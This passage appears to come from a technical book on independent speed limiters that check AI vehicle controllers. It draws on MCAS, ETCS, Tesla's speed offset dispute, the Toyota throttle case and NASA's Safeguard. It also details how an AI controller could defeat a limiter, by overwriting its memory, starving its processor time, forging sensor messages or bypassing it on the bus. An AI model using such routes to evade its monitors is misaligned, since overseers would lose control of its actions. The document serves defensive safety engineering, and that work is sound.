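Bad data can also make a protective function cause an accident. Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off, its left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15. MCAS acted on the left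 reading, and the crash killed 157 people.

The MCAS software did what its specification required; the flaw was in the requirements, as in most software accidents by Leveson's account. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also lets MCAS act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never more strongly than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

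Like the updated MCAS, a speed limiter can compare readings from different sensors. When the readings disagree, MCAS can switch off because an airliner can fly without it, but a limiter has to bring the vehicle to its safe state. It should usually do this gently, since the higher reading may be the false one.

### Where a changing limit can come from

A single fixed cap suits a delivery robot, but a car needs to go 120 km/h on one road and 30 on the next. A cap high enough for the first road won't stop the car from speeding on the second. The limiter can get the limit for each road from four main sources.

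| Source | What it needs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stored constant | Nothing outside the limiter | Too high for slow areas |
| Map and positioning | A current map and a position fix | Misses temporary limits; may pick the wrong road |
| Camera that reads signs | Visible signs and recognition software | Misses hidden signs; may read one meant for another lane |
| Signal from the infrastructure | Transmitters along every route | Gives no limit where nobody has installed one |

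Position errors matter most where areas with different speed limits are side by side. Satellite positioning is often off by several meters, and a bike lane may be only two meters from the sidewalk. Dot could use a map to identify which street it is on, but not to determine reliably whether it is in the lane where 20 mph is allowed or on the sidewalk beside it.

A camera can pick up a temporary sign at roadworks that no map includes. But reading signs usually takes a trained neural network, so a limiter that read them would contain the kind of component it is meant to guard against. If it took the limit from the AI controller's own cameras, it would share the AI controller's mistakes. Some limits also apply only at certain times, such as those in school zones. The University of Queensland (2026) found that these limits caused problems in a 100-day road trial of Tesla's driving system.

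A limiter can combine the sources by enforcing the lowest of the fixed cap, the map's limit and the sign's limit, so a wrong map can never raise the speed above the cap. But if the camera picks up the 50 km/h sign for an exit ramp, the limiter could slow a car sharply on the motorway. It can reduce that danger by slowing the vehicle gradually when the limit drops and braking hard only to enforce the fixed cap.

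### How trains receive their limits

Railways have solved this problem with equipment beside the track. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), supervision works like this:

1. The track equipment tells the train how far it may go, the speed limits on the way and the gradients. In the simpler version, transponders between the rails transmit this as the train passes over them. In the more advanced one, a control center sends it by radio, and the transponders serve mainly as position markers.
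2. The onboard computer measures the distance from the last transponder, using wheel sensors and often radar. The possible error grows with distance, so the computer assumes that the front of the train is as far forward as the error allows.
3. For each lower limit ahead, the computer calculates a braking curve, the highest speed at each point from which the train can still slow down in time.
4. It compares the train's speed with the curve all the time. If the train goes too fast, the computer first warns the driver, then applies the brakes.

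In its simplest form, the braking curve is

v = √(v₁² + 2bx),

where v₁ is the lower limit, b the deceleration the brakes can be relied on to deliver and x the distance left before the limit begins. Take a bend with a limit of 80 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s². The train may do 157 km/h at 1,000 m from the bend, 124 at 500 m and 91 at 100 m. The real calculation also allows for the gradient and for the seconds it takes the brakes to build up force.

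Where the limit is constant, ETCS allows a small margin. If the limit is 100 km/h, it warns the driver above 104 km/h and applies the emergency brakes above 107.5 km/h. It also has set responses to missing information. The computer can brake the train if it receives no radio messages for too long or if an expected transponder doesn't appear.

On some lines, including the central section of London's Thameslink, software can drive the train under ETCS supervision. ETCS brakes the train at the same thresholds whether software or a person is driving. This is a doer/checker design with a variable limit, and its main strength is that the limit reaches the checker without passing through the doer. The design depends on railways controlling their tracks and keeping an accurate record of every limit. No one does both for all the roads a car might use, and cars also have to deal with cyclists and parked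 vans that no transmitter reports.

### The EU's speed assistance rule

The nearest equivalent on European roads is intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which has been compulsory in all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024. The European Commission set out the technical rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021). An ISA system must show the driver the speed limit it has detected, and must either warn a driver who exceeds that limit or hold the car to it.

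If a manufacturer chooses the second option, the system must start reducing engine power within 1.5 seconds. In cars and vans it may also brake, but the deceleration must not exceed 3 m/s². The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder, and can switch the whole system off until the vehicle is next started.

The accuracy requirement is modest. On a test drive of about 400 km, the system must have the right limit for at least 90% of the distance, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. It has up to two seconds after passing a sign to register the new limit, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 28 m in that time. The requirement applies to undamaged signs that aren't obstructed or hidden by weather, and the system doesn't have to account for limits that vary with the time of day.

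These terms are reasonable for a system that helps a human driver. The regulation calls ISA a "best-effort driver assistance system" and keeps the driver responsible, because signs may be missing, vandalized or badly placed. It also says cameras combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date maps perform best. But ISA is not a safeguard against an AI controller, because a manufacturer may have it switch off, without telling the driver, while an automated system that monitors the road is controlling the speed.

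Some American lawmakers want stricter limiters for dangerous drivers. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2026 lets courts order a speed-limiting device for some people convicted of reckless driving. A bill in New York's 2025–2026 legislative session would require one for drivers who repeatedly get speeding tickets. These devices find the car's position by satellite, look up the limit on a map and hold the engine back. They are closer in purpose to a limiter for an AI, because a court orders one when it doesn't trust the driver to slow down. They are still subject to errors in the map and the satellite signal.

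### Tesla's speed margin

Tesla's supervised driving system shows what can happen when the software that drives the car also works out the speed limit. The system steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets and motorways while the driver watches. Tesla sold it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in autumn 2026. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave it provisional approval in April 2026, and other countries followed.

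The system detects speed limits with cameras and map data, but two functions allow the car to exceed them. Speed Offset lets the driver set a margin above the limit, originally up to 50%, which would permit 180 km/h where the limit is 120. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car's top speed to the surrounding traffic.

In July 2026 Johanna.be, a Brussels group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla with the system for three days and about 400 km, mostly on slow streets. *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the car broke the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h segments tested, averaging 44 km/h. It also exceeded 20 km/h in 42% of the shared residential streets. On the injury curve for cars in the previous section, a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h has a 41% risk of serious injury, compared with 16% at 30 km/h.

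Much of the problem was the detected limit. In most of the 30 km/h zones, the screen showed a limit of 50. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the screen also showed the car had recognized the roadside 30 km/h signs. Something else in the system overruled them. A rule that enforced the lower of the two limits would have held the car to 30 in those zones.

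The official site *Brussels, City 30* gives the city's general speed limit as 30 km/h, with 50 or 70 on certain major roads. Software that defaulted to 50 when unsure would be wrong on most streets, though Johanna.be's results don't establish that this was the cause.

The error also weakens the human check, because a driver who glances at the screen sees 44 km/h under a limit of 50 and has no reason to step in. An ISA warning based on the same detected limit would not trigger. Johanna.be compared the display to a passenger who keeps reassuring the driver that the limit is 50.

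The test was small, and the group has a cause to promote. The group chose streets where speeding does the most harm, so its percentages don't describe European driving in general. It also credited the car with yielding to pedestrians and cyclists, often before it had to. But the display showed 50 km/h in most of one city's 30 km/h zones, a systematic error that would probably appear in a larger sample too.

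### What Tesla and the authorities answered

Tesla did not respond to Reuters about the test. In *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, it had already asked for an exemption so that the car could exceed the detected limit to match surrounding traffic. Tesla argues that the detected limit is sometimes wrong, and that a car holding to a limit that is too low could become an obstacle.

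To support this, Tesla analyzed 708 randomly chosen moments when a car in its European test fleet was exceeding the detected speed limit, of which 680 remained after it excluded slow traffic. In 98% of these, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it, and it was never going faster than the fastest of them.

This shows that the cars kept pace with traffic, but not that they kept to the law, because the traffic may have been speeding. Every sample also had another vehicle close by, so the analysis doesn't cover a Tesla on an empty residential street. Tesla selected only moments when the car was over the detected limit, so the figures can't show how often that happens.

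Tesla's test results from six other European cities look much better than the Brussels results. The car passed 196 of 199 tests on streets where pedestrians have priority and 649 of 652 in school zones. However, a test counted as a failure only if the safety driver took over, so the results depend partly on whether Tesla's drivers considered 30 km/h in a 20 km/h zone a reason to intervene.

The approving authorities relied mainly on the driver. A Flemish transport ministry spokesperson told Reuters that the driver "remains 100% responsible" and described the software as a learning system that adapts over time. Danish and Estonian officials gave similar answers about responsibility, according to an earlier Claims Journal report. RDW replied that it would consider Johanna.be's findings in its monitoring. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* defends the approval itself,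 citing more than 1,000 test runs by the agency and a comparison with recent Teslas that lack the system.

This answer is somewhat persuasive for a supervised car, where an attentive driver can brake at any time, but it fails for a driverless one. Without a driver, the authorities would need something else to catch a wrong limit, and a limiter that took its limit from the driving software could not catch one.

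### The objections and the cut to 10%

Sweden's Transport Administration objected to the speeding itself. According to Claims Journal, the agency wrote in an April 30 letter that letting automated systems routinely exceed the limit "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits" of automation. It recommended that EU countries vote against Tesla's system unless the company removed the function.

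The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group based in Brussels, went further in September, arguing that Speed Offset breaches UN and EU rules and asking governments to reject both speed functions (ETSC, 2026). In a letter to ministers, it also disputed the claimed benefit, saying that independent research had found no safety gain from this kind of assisted driving beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires.

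On November 3, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The margin now returns to zero each time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, 2026, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*). According to the same report, Germany had offered its vote in return for a 10% ceiling and a new name. Later in November, RDW approved further restrictions, including requiring drivers to hold the wheel above 130 km/h (San Vicente, 2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*).

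The cut removes the most extreme speeds. At a limit of 120 km/h, the highest setting now permits 132 km/h instead of 180. The cut doesn't meet Sweden's demand, since the car can still exceed the limit by design. It also doesn't correct a misread sign, because the car adds the 10% to the limit it has detected. If the car reads a 30 km/h limit as 50, the new margin still lets it drive at 55.

By early December 2026 the EU had not voted. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the meeting had moved to December 15. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. France, which had been among the most vocal critics on speed, said on December 4 that it would vote in favor, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

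The terms could still change. In *Tesla Assisted Driving*, Jakobi describes a letter in which the European Commission said that all parties still considered technical changes necessary before an EU-wide approval. If the proposal fails, the national approvals already granted will lapse after six months.

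## Separating the limiter's hardware

A limiter with its own speed sensor can still fail along with the AI controller if the two share other hardware, especially the processor, memory, power supply, clock, sensor wiring or the last connection to the motor or brakes.

### What the two should not share

A limiter that shares a processor with the AI stops working if the AI's software crashes or takes up all the processor's time. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) warns that any line of code on a processor can have arbitrary effects elsewhere on it. Engineers would therefore have to check all the software on the chip for dangerous errors, including parts that seem unrelated to safety, and nobody can do that for a large AI controller.

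If the limiter shares memory with the AI, an error in the AI's software can overwrite the speed cap or the speed reading. Radiation or electrical noise can also flip a stored bit, and a single flip can change a stored 20 to 84. Bits can flip in the limiter's own memory too, so chips made for safety work store extra check bits that reveal the change.

Low voltage is more dangerous than a complete loss of power, because it can make both chips misbehave while they keep running. The limiter needs its own voltage regulator and a circuit that detects when the voltage is out of range. It can use the vehicle's main battery as long as the vehicle stops when that battery fails.

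A digital chip measures time by counting the ticks of an oscillator, called its clock. If the clock runs 10% fast, a limiter that times the gap between wheel-sensor teeth will measure 20 mph as 18.2. If the limiter shares a clock with another component and that clock stops, both freeze. Many chips have a watchdog, a timer that resets the processor unless the software regularly restarts it, but a watchdog on the same clock freezes too.

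Wires that share a connector or cable can fail together when water gets in or something crushes them. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes a more unusual case. Toyota's accelerator pedals contained two position sensors so that the engine computer could compare their outputs. In one faulty pedal, a hair-like crystal called a tin whisker had grown from tin plating and connected the two outputs.

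The limiter needs its own way to cut power to the motor, such as a relay or the drive's safe torque off input, and its own connection to the brakes, because the motor electronics may be faulty.

### Placing the limiter after the AI

The limiter has to come after the AI controller in the command path because anything after the limiter can undo the limit. If the limiter capped the speed in the AI's driving plan and the AI then converted that plan into motor torque, an error in the conversion would reach the motor unchecked.

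*Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), a Carnegie Mellon University patent, describes a "safety gate" after each driving component. The component may fail "arbitrarily, even maliciously," but the gate blocks any output that fails its validity check. A second, simpler component with its own gate can take over. If neither produces a valid command, the vehicle receives a default one.

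There must also be no route to the motor that bypasses the limiter. Computers in a vehicle usually communicate over a shared data bus, and on the most common type any device can send any message. If the motor electronics are on the AI's bus, the AI can send them torque requests directly. A service port, a remote-driving link or a separate parking mode can also bypass the limiter. The AI's cable should therefore end at the limiter, and a separate cable should run from there to the motor electronics. A cutoff on the motor's power adds protection against routes the designers missed, because it stops the torque whichever way the command arrived.

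A limiter that stops the vehicle by sending a signal can't do so if it loses power. Designers therefore let the motor run only while the limiter sends a signal that holds a relay closed. If a fuse blows or a wire breaks, the relay opens, the motor loses power and spring-loaded brakes engage. The signal should be a series of pulses from the running program, because a crashed chip can leave a steady output stuck on. Similarly, two springs in Toyota's throttle returned the valve nearly to idle when its motor lost power.

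*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a safety supervisor send a "live signal" to the main driving system, so that the system can tell if the supervisor has stopped working. In a design meant to guard against the AI, this signal should go to the relay or the motor electronics instead, because otherwise the AI controller decides what to do when its own supervisor fails.

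The drawback is that every loose connector stops the vehicle. In *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Vyas and Xu point out that robotaxis that stop after a major failure disrupt traffic. They favor systems that keep going at reduced performance.

### Four degrees of separation

Engineers can choose among four broad options, which they can also combine.

| Option | Cost | Flexibility | What it still shares with the AI |
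|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor core on the AI's chip | Lowest, if the chip already has a spare core | High: engineers can change the software | Power, chip package, and often clock and memory |
| Safety microcontroller with paired cores | One more chip and its testing | High | Circuit board, and often power supply and connectors |
| Separate board | Board, housing, cables and usually sensors | High | Battery, and perhaps motor electronics |
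| Electrical or mechanical limit | Often cheap parts, but costly to change later | Very low | Motor, gears or battery |

A monitor core keeps running when the AI's software crashes on the other cores. The operating system and memory protection partly determine how well it resists interference from that software. Overheating or a bad supply voltage can still disable the whole chip, so a monitor core works better as an extra layer than as the only limiter.

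A safety microcontroller is a small computer on a chip, built to detect its own faults. In one type, two cores run the same program and a circuit compares their results at every step. Zhang's *Autonomous SAE Car* describes one from Texas Instruments. One core's layout is flipped and rotated 90 degrees relative to the other's, the two are more than 100 micrometers apart, and one runs two clock cycles behind. At the chip's top speed of 300 MHz, that delay is about 7 nanoseconds. A voltage spike therefore hits the cores at different points in the program and is unlikely to cause the same error in both.

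Paired cores detect hardware faults but not mistakes in the program, because both cores compute the same wrong answer. Koopman and colleagues make the same objection to running identical software on two computers. This weakness matters less for a limiter, whose program is short enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

Putting that microcontroller on a separate board gives it its own regulator and connectors. Engineers can also mount the board away from the AI's computer, so that a leak or an overheated part is less likely to affect both. Vyas and Xu warn that redundancy adds cost, complexity and new points of failure. An extra cable can break, for example, though in a machine designed to stop when it loses power, a break usually causes a delay rather than a hazard.

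An electrical or mechanical limit needs no program. A simple electric motor generates a voltage that rises with its speed, and it stops accelerating when that voltage nearly equals the battery's. The vehicle's top speed on level ground is then roughly

v = VC/(kG),

where V is the battery voltage, C the wheel's circumference, k the voltage the motor generates per revolution per second, and G the number of motor turns for each turn of the wheel. With a 48 V battery, a 1.5 m wheel, k = 0.96 and G = 8.4, this gives 8.9 m/s, or 20 mph.

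No software update can change the gears, but the limit is crude. When the battery's voltage has dropped by a fifth, the robot can reach only 16 mph. It can still exceed 20 mph going down a steep hill, and some motor electronics can weaken the motor's magnetic field so that the motor turns faster than the formula's maximum. A lower cap for a new city would require new gears.

A sensible design for a delivery robot uses a paired-core microcontroller on a separate board to enforce the exact speed cap, and gearing that prevents much higher speeds on level ground.

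### Three levels of engine monitoring

Carmakers have been checking one computer with another for decades. Once electronics replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine, a computer fault could make a car accelerate by itself. According to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), Audi, BMW, Porsche, Volkswagen and Daimler found that their monitoring systems were nearly alike and agreed to standardize them. The resulting scheme, E-Gas, has three levels:

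1. **Function.** The main processor reads the pedal, works out how much torque the driver wants, and sets the throttle, fuel and ignition. It also checks its sensors for implausible readings.
2. **Function monitor.** Separate code on the same processor calculates, in a simpler way, the most torque that the pedal position permits. It compares this with an estimate of the torque the engine is actually producing. If the engine produces too much for longer than a set time, the monitor limits or cuts its power.
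3. **Processor monitor.** A separate chip repeatedly sends the processor a question, which is simply a number. The processor runs the number through test calculations and has to return the right answer within a set time window. After several wrong or badly timed answers, the chip disables the throttle's electronics itself. The processor occasionally gives a wrong answer on purpose to check that the chip notices.

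The third level is needed because the first two share a processor. The separate chip contains no engine-specific logic, so it can be small and cheap. But correct answers to its test calculations show only that the processor can still do those calculations. Another part of the program could have stopped without being detected, unless the test also covers that part.

In *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer who applied the scheme to something other than a combustion engine expects its core principles to hold for any kind of project. E-Gas checks that the engine delivers no more than the driver requested, but in a driverless vehicle the AI controller makes the request. If it requests 40 mph and the motor delivers that speed, none of the three levels detects a fault. An AI-driven vehicle therefore also needs a limiter that compares its speed with a cap that doesn't depend on the request.

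### The dispute over Toyota's throttle

Toyota introduced an electronic throttle on the Camry in the 2002 model year. Between 2000 and 2010, the US road safety agency received 3,054 reports of unintended acceleration in Toyota vehicles. In 2010, the agency asked NASA to investigate whether the electronics could be the cause.

NASA found a main processor and a monitor chip, each with its own clock and watchdog. The throttle motor received power only when both enabled it, so either could shut the motor off. The computer also cut the fuel above 2,500 rpm if either pedal sensor showed that the driver had released the pedal.

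The main processor and the monitor chip still shared some parts. The pedal signals reached the main processor through a converter on the monitor chip, and a single regulator provided their 5-volt supply. The fuel cut worked even if the throttle was stuck open, but it ran on the main processor, so a software fault there could disable it along with the throttle control.

NASA tested six cars whose owners had complained, exposed them to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels, and examined more than 280,000 lines of code. It identified two theoretical ways the throttle could open wide without the car recording a fault. In one, two precise electrical faults imitate a pressed pedal. In the other, the main processor opens the throttle while still correctly handling fuel, ignition, the watchdog and its messages to the monitor chip. NASA found no sign of the first in the cars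 it examined and no path in the code that led to the second.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had described, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur." Complaints had risen with publicity, but had not risen consistently when models got the new throttle. In a statement from the U.S. Department of Transportation, a NASA engineer said the agency had found "no evidence" of an electronic cause. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said there was no such cause, which was more than NASA had established.

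Dunn (2013) reports in *Toyota's killer firmware* that an Oklahoma court ruled against Toyota on October 24, 2013, in a jury trial over a 2005 Camry crash in which one occupant died. The engine computer's software was central to the trial.

Philip Koopman, a co-inventor of the safety gates, was one of the plaintiffs' experts. In slides about the case, Koopman (2014) points out that the monitor chip also ran software, which NASA had not analyzed. He says NASA worked to a tight timeline with limited information and never cleared the system.

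Another expert, Michael Barr, studied the code for far longer. *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a mailing-list summary of his testimony, says he found that a single software task set the throttle, ran the cruise control, carried out several fail-safes and reported faults. He also found a way that memory could become corrupted. If corruption stopped that task, the throttle could stay open while some of the protections stopped working.

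Barr showed a plausible mechanism but couldn't show that it had caused this crash. NASA had noted that the cars kept no record of what their software was doing before an incident, so neither side had that evidence. The jury had to decide only what was more likely than not. In tests Barr presented, pressing the brake after the task had stopped running still closed the throttle through another check. But if the driver was already braking when the task stopped, the check acted only after she released the brake. NASA also noted that drivers sometimes press the wrong pedal, though it couldn't say how often.

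Whoever was right about the crash, Toyota's design put protections against the throttle-control task's failure inside that same task, which limiter designers should avoid. Separate processors don't protect against a false request that looks genuine. NASA found no possible system-level protection against pedal faults that imitate a valid signal. A speed limiter can still act because it measures the vehicle's speed, so it works whether or not the request was genuine. It wouldn't prevent a sudden lurch in a parking lot at a speed below the cap.

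### Safeguard, a separate boundary enforcer for drones

NASA built Safeguard to keep small drones inside permitted airspace even if their autopilots fail. Most drones with such boundaries enforce them in software on the autopilot's own processor, using satellite positioning, but Safeguard is a separate unit. In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe it as a very simple system that constrains a more complex one, which makes it a doer/checker design. The original design paper, by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, includes speed limits among the rules Safeguard can enforce, though the flight tests concentrated on boundaries.

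Before takeoff, the operator loads the hard boundary that the drone must never cross. Safeguard then calculates a terminate boundary far enough inside it that a drone shut down there can't reach the hard one. If the motors stop at height h, a drone moving at speed v travels about

ε = v√(2h/g)

before it hits the ground, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and air resistance is ignored. At a height of 30 m, that is 20 m for a drone flying at 8 m/s and 5 m for one flying at 2 m/s. The hard boundary corresponds to a limiter's cap and the terminate boundary to its trip point. Farther inside is a warning boundary, which gives the autopilot a chance to turn back.

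Safeguard has two output lines. The warning line normally goes to the autopilot. The terminate line goes to a separate mechanism that can cut the motors' power or open a parachute, so that line doesn't depend on the autopilot. The prototype got its position from both satellites and a network of ground transmitters. Its software checked that position against the boundaries using two different geometric methods, and the engineers verified this software with mathematical proof.

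In one series of flights at NASA's Langley center, the team left Safeguard's outputs unconnected and flew a drone across a boundary repeatedly, with no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, the flight plan led the drone at 8 m/s toward a no-fly zone over a road junction. With the autopilot working, Safeguard's warnings made the drone back away three times. The team then simulated an autopilot failure in which the drone ignored the warnings. When the drone reached the terminate boundary, Safeguard triggered a landing, and the drone stayed out of the zone.

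The team used a controlled landing instead of a motor cutoff in many tests, including this one, to avoid wrecking drones. A controlled landing needs something that can still fly the drone, so the test is better evidence for Safeguard's detection than for its final cutoff. The team still had to allow for wind and make the hardware more rugged. It estimated that a finished unit could measure one by two by three inches and weigh eight ounces, small enough for many delivery robots.

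NASA has continued this line of work. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of small drones with a monitor that runs independently of the "unassured autopilot." The monitor assesses risk during the flight and can start an emergency maneuver automatically or leave it to the pilot.

### A student race car's safety board

Students at the University of Western Australia faced similar choices on a much smaller budget. Their driverless car is a converted electric racer. Since 2013, its safety system had consisted of two parts. One was a circuit with no software, which compared the steering motor's current and the brake sensors' voltages with set values to detect a person taking over. The other was a microcontroller called the safety supervisor, which cut the drive power if the navigation computer stopped sending a regular heartbeat signal.

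The circuit without software was independent but hard to adjust. Huang (2019), in *Redesign the Safety System of an Autonomous Formula SAE-Electric Vehicle*, reports that vibration could shift the brake mechanism slightly, making the circuit command braking by mistake, and someone then had to reset it by hand. Its relay also needed power to disconnect the motors, so it couldn't have disconnected them if it lost power.

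Huang and Zhang replaced both parts with one printed circuit board, controlled by the paired-core chip from Texas Instruments. The board's relays can disconnect the throttle and steering signals. Each relay has a second set of contacts that signals to the chip whether the relay has moved, which helps the chip detect a stuck relay.

The supervisor's starting procedure guards against the car lurching forward when someone switches it on. The operator must hold a button for eight seconds to enable the drive, then keep holding it for another four until the system latches. Power cuts out if the operator releases the button early or if there is a throttle signal at any point in the 16-second sequence, which is long enough for the operator to step away.

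The new board has a much better chip but less separation. Huang acknowledges that the old circuit kept working when the microcontroller or its code failed. To save space, the students moved that circuit's functions onto the new board, where they depend on the same programmable chip as everything else. A small independent circuit that cut the drive power when the chip stopped responding would have kept some of the old protection.

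The students tested the board on the bench with a multimeter and an oscilloscope, so their results are weak evidence of how well it would work under vibration on the track. Zhang's list of the supervisor's functions doesn't include a speed cap. The board can measure the throttle voltage and cut off a command that is too high, but this limits torque, and a car can reach a high speed on modest torque given enough time. The board already has a relay to cut the throttle, so to turn it into a speed limiter, the students would need to add a wheel-speed signal and a trip point.

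## Separating the software on a shared computer

A separate board adds cost, weight and wiring, so many makers prefer to run safety functions on the same computer as everything else. Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, attribute this trend to size, weight, power and cost. Engineers call the result a mixed-criticality system because programs of high and low importance to safety share its hardware. NVIDIA, for example, makes a car chip called DRIVE AGX Thor that runs both the automated driving and the cockpit displays, and advertises a lower system cost. A limiter needs so little computing power that including it on such a chip adds almost nothing to the hardware cost.

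### What freedom from interference requires

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for road vehicles, allows software of different integrity levels on one computer. According to AUTOSAR (2024), an industry partnership that publishes a common design for vehicle software, the standard requires the maker either to develop all the software to the highest level present or to ensure "freedom from interference" for the higher-level parts. Nobody can yet develop a large neural network to the level a limiter needs, so a maker who puts both on one computer has to keep the network from interfering with the limiter.

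*A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017) quotes the standard's definition of freedom from interference as the "absence of cascading failures between two or more elements" that could violate a safety requirement. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail. A power cut that stops both the AI controller and the limiter is a common-cause failure rather than a cascading one, so software that is free from interference can still fail all at once.

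The requirement for a limiter is that the AI controller must not be able to corrupt the limiter's memory, use up its processor time or falsify its messages. Engineers can check each of these by fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose to see whether the protection works.

### Protecting the limiter's memory

Suppose an error in the AI's software changes the limiter's trip point to a speed higher than the vehicle can reach. The limiter keeps running and appears to work, but it no longer limits the vehicle's speed, and people may not notice until the vehicle goes too fast.

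The usual remedy is a memory protection unit, a circuit that checks every memory access against a table of permitted regions. The operating system groups programs into partitions, each with its own memory, and loads the right table whenever the processor switches partitions. If the AI controller tries to write to the limiter's memory, the circuit blocks the write and alerts the operating system, which responds as the designers specified. Only software running in the processor's privileged mode can change the table, so the AI controller must never run in that mode.

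AUTOSAR describes several gaps in memory protection. Programs in the same partition can still corrupt each other's memory, and software that the designers have marked as trusted may run without protection. On some chips, the memory protection unit sits inside one processor core and controls only that core, so other cores and devices that access memory directly can bypass it. An AI controller's neural network usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which accesses memory directly, so a separate circuit called an IOMMU has to check those accesses.

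Engineers can test the protection by running a program in the AI's partition that tries to write to every address the limiter uses. They then repeat the attempt through the GPU and every other device that can copy memory. The hardware should block every attempt and leave the limiter's values unchanged.

### Reserving processor time

Even with its memory intact, a speed limiter fails if the AI's software leaves it no processor time, because the vehicle can then exceed its speed cap between checks.

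One remedy is a fixed timetable, which might reserve the first millisecond of every ten for the limiter, whatever the other programs are doing. The AUTOSAR operating system uses budgets instead. It limits how long a task may run, how long it may lock a shared resource or disable interrupts, and how often it may start. The limit on locking is necessary because even a low-priority task can block the limiter by locking a resource the limiter needs.

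A watchdog can detect a limiter that has stopped. In the simplest method, the limiter reports to the watchdog at one point in its program on every cycle, and the watchdog reacts if it gets too many or too few reports. Another method measures the time between two points in the program. AUTOSAR warns that this method misses a task that stops between the two points, because the watchdog calculates the time only when the task reaches the second one. A limiter therefore needs at least the first method.

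The watchdog may respond by restarting the computer. The limiter doesn't run during a restart, so the motor must lose power whenever the limiter's signal stops, as in the relay design described earlier.

Engineers test the limiter's timing by running endless loops in the AI's partition, flooding the processor with interrupts and holding locks for as long as possible. They record the longest gap between the limiter's checks and compare it with the delay they allowed for when setting the trip point. They should also run the real driving model at full load during the test, since a simple loop barely uses the memory.

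### Checking the messages

The limiter relies on messages that carry the measured speed. If these messages pass through software that the limiter shares with the AI, a fault in that software can change or delay them. For example, the reading might freeze at 12 mph while the vehicle accelerates to 24 mph, even though each message looks normal on its own.

In AUTOSAR's remedy, the sender adds information that lets the receiver check each message:

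| Check | How it works | Faults it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | Goes up with every message | Repeated, missing or reordered messages |
| Timeout | The receiver notices that the counter has stopped rising | Lost or late messages |
| Data ID | The sender includes an agreed number in the checksum calculation | Messages from the wrong sender |
| Checksum | The receiver recalculates it from the contents | Altered data |

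The shortest version has an 8-bit checksum with 256 possible values, so a randomly garbled message has about a 1 in 256 chance of matching its checksum. A longer version uses 32 bits, which cuts the chance to about 1 in 4 billion.

These checks guard against faults, but the checksum formula is public, so software that has the ID and the current count can forge a message that passes. *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles*, a 2025 literature review, lists signed data among the available protections. A signature made with a secret key stops the AI controller from forging messages as long as the controller can't access the key. Wiring a speed sensor directly to the limiter's own input is simpler than signing the data.

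A test bench can replay old messages, flip single bits, hold messages back and send them with the wrong ID. The limiter should reject them all and bring the vehicle to its safe state if good readings don't resume in time.

### Hypervisors and separation kernels

Some software has to load the memory tables and divide up processor time, and an error in it can remove every protection at once. Linux is a poor choice for this job because millions of lines of its code can run in privileged mode.

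A hypervisor is smaller than an operating system and runs several of them side by side, each in its own virtual machine. Linux can run the AI in one virtual machine while a simple real-time operating system runs the limiter in another. A separation kernel is even smaller and does little except keep partitions apart and carry the messages the designers allow between them.

According to Costa and colleagues, a hypervisor that assigns all resources at startup separates memory well but can't fully separate timing. The partitions still share a cache, main memory and the bus that connects them.

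Engineers can test a hypervisor by attacking it from inside a partition, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no other attack would work. For stronger evidence, they need a mathematical proof.

### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a small operating system kernel with about 10,000 lines of C code. A program on it can use memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that names an object and the actions permitted on it. The proof that it enforces these rules has several layers, which seL4's developers describe on the project's website:

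1. The C code does exactly what the kernel's specification requires and nothing else.
2. For some processors, the compiled program matches the C code, so engineers don't have to trust the compiler.
3. The specification prevents a program from changing data without permission, interfering with other programs' access to resources or reading their data without permission.

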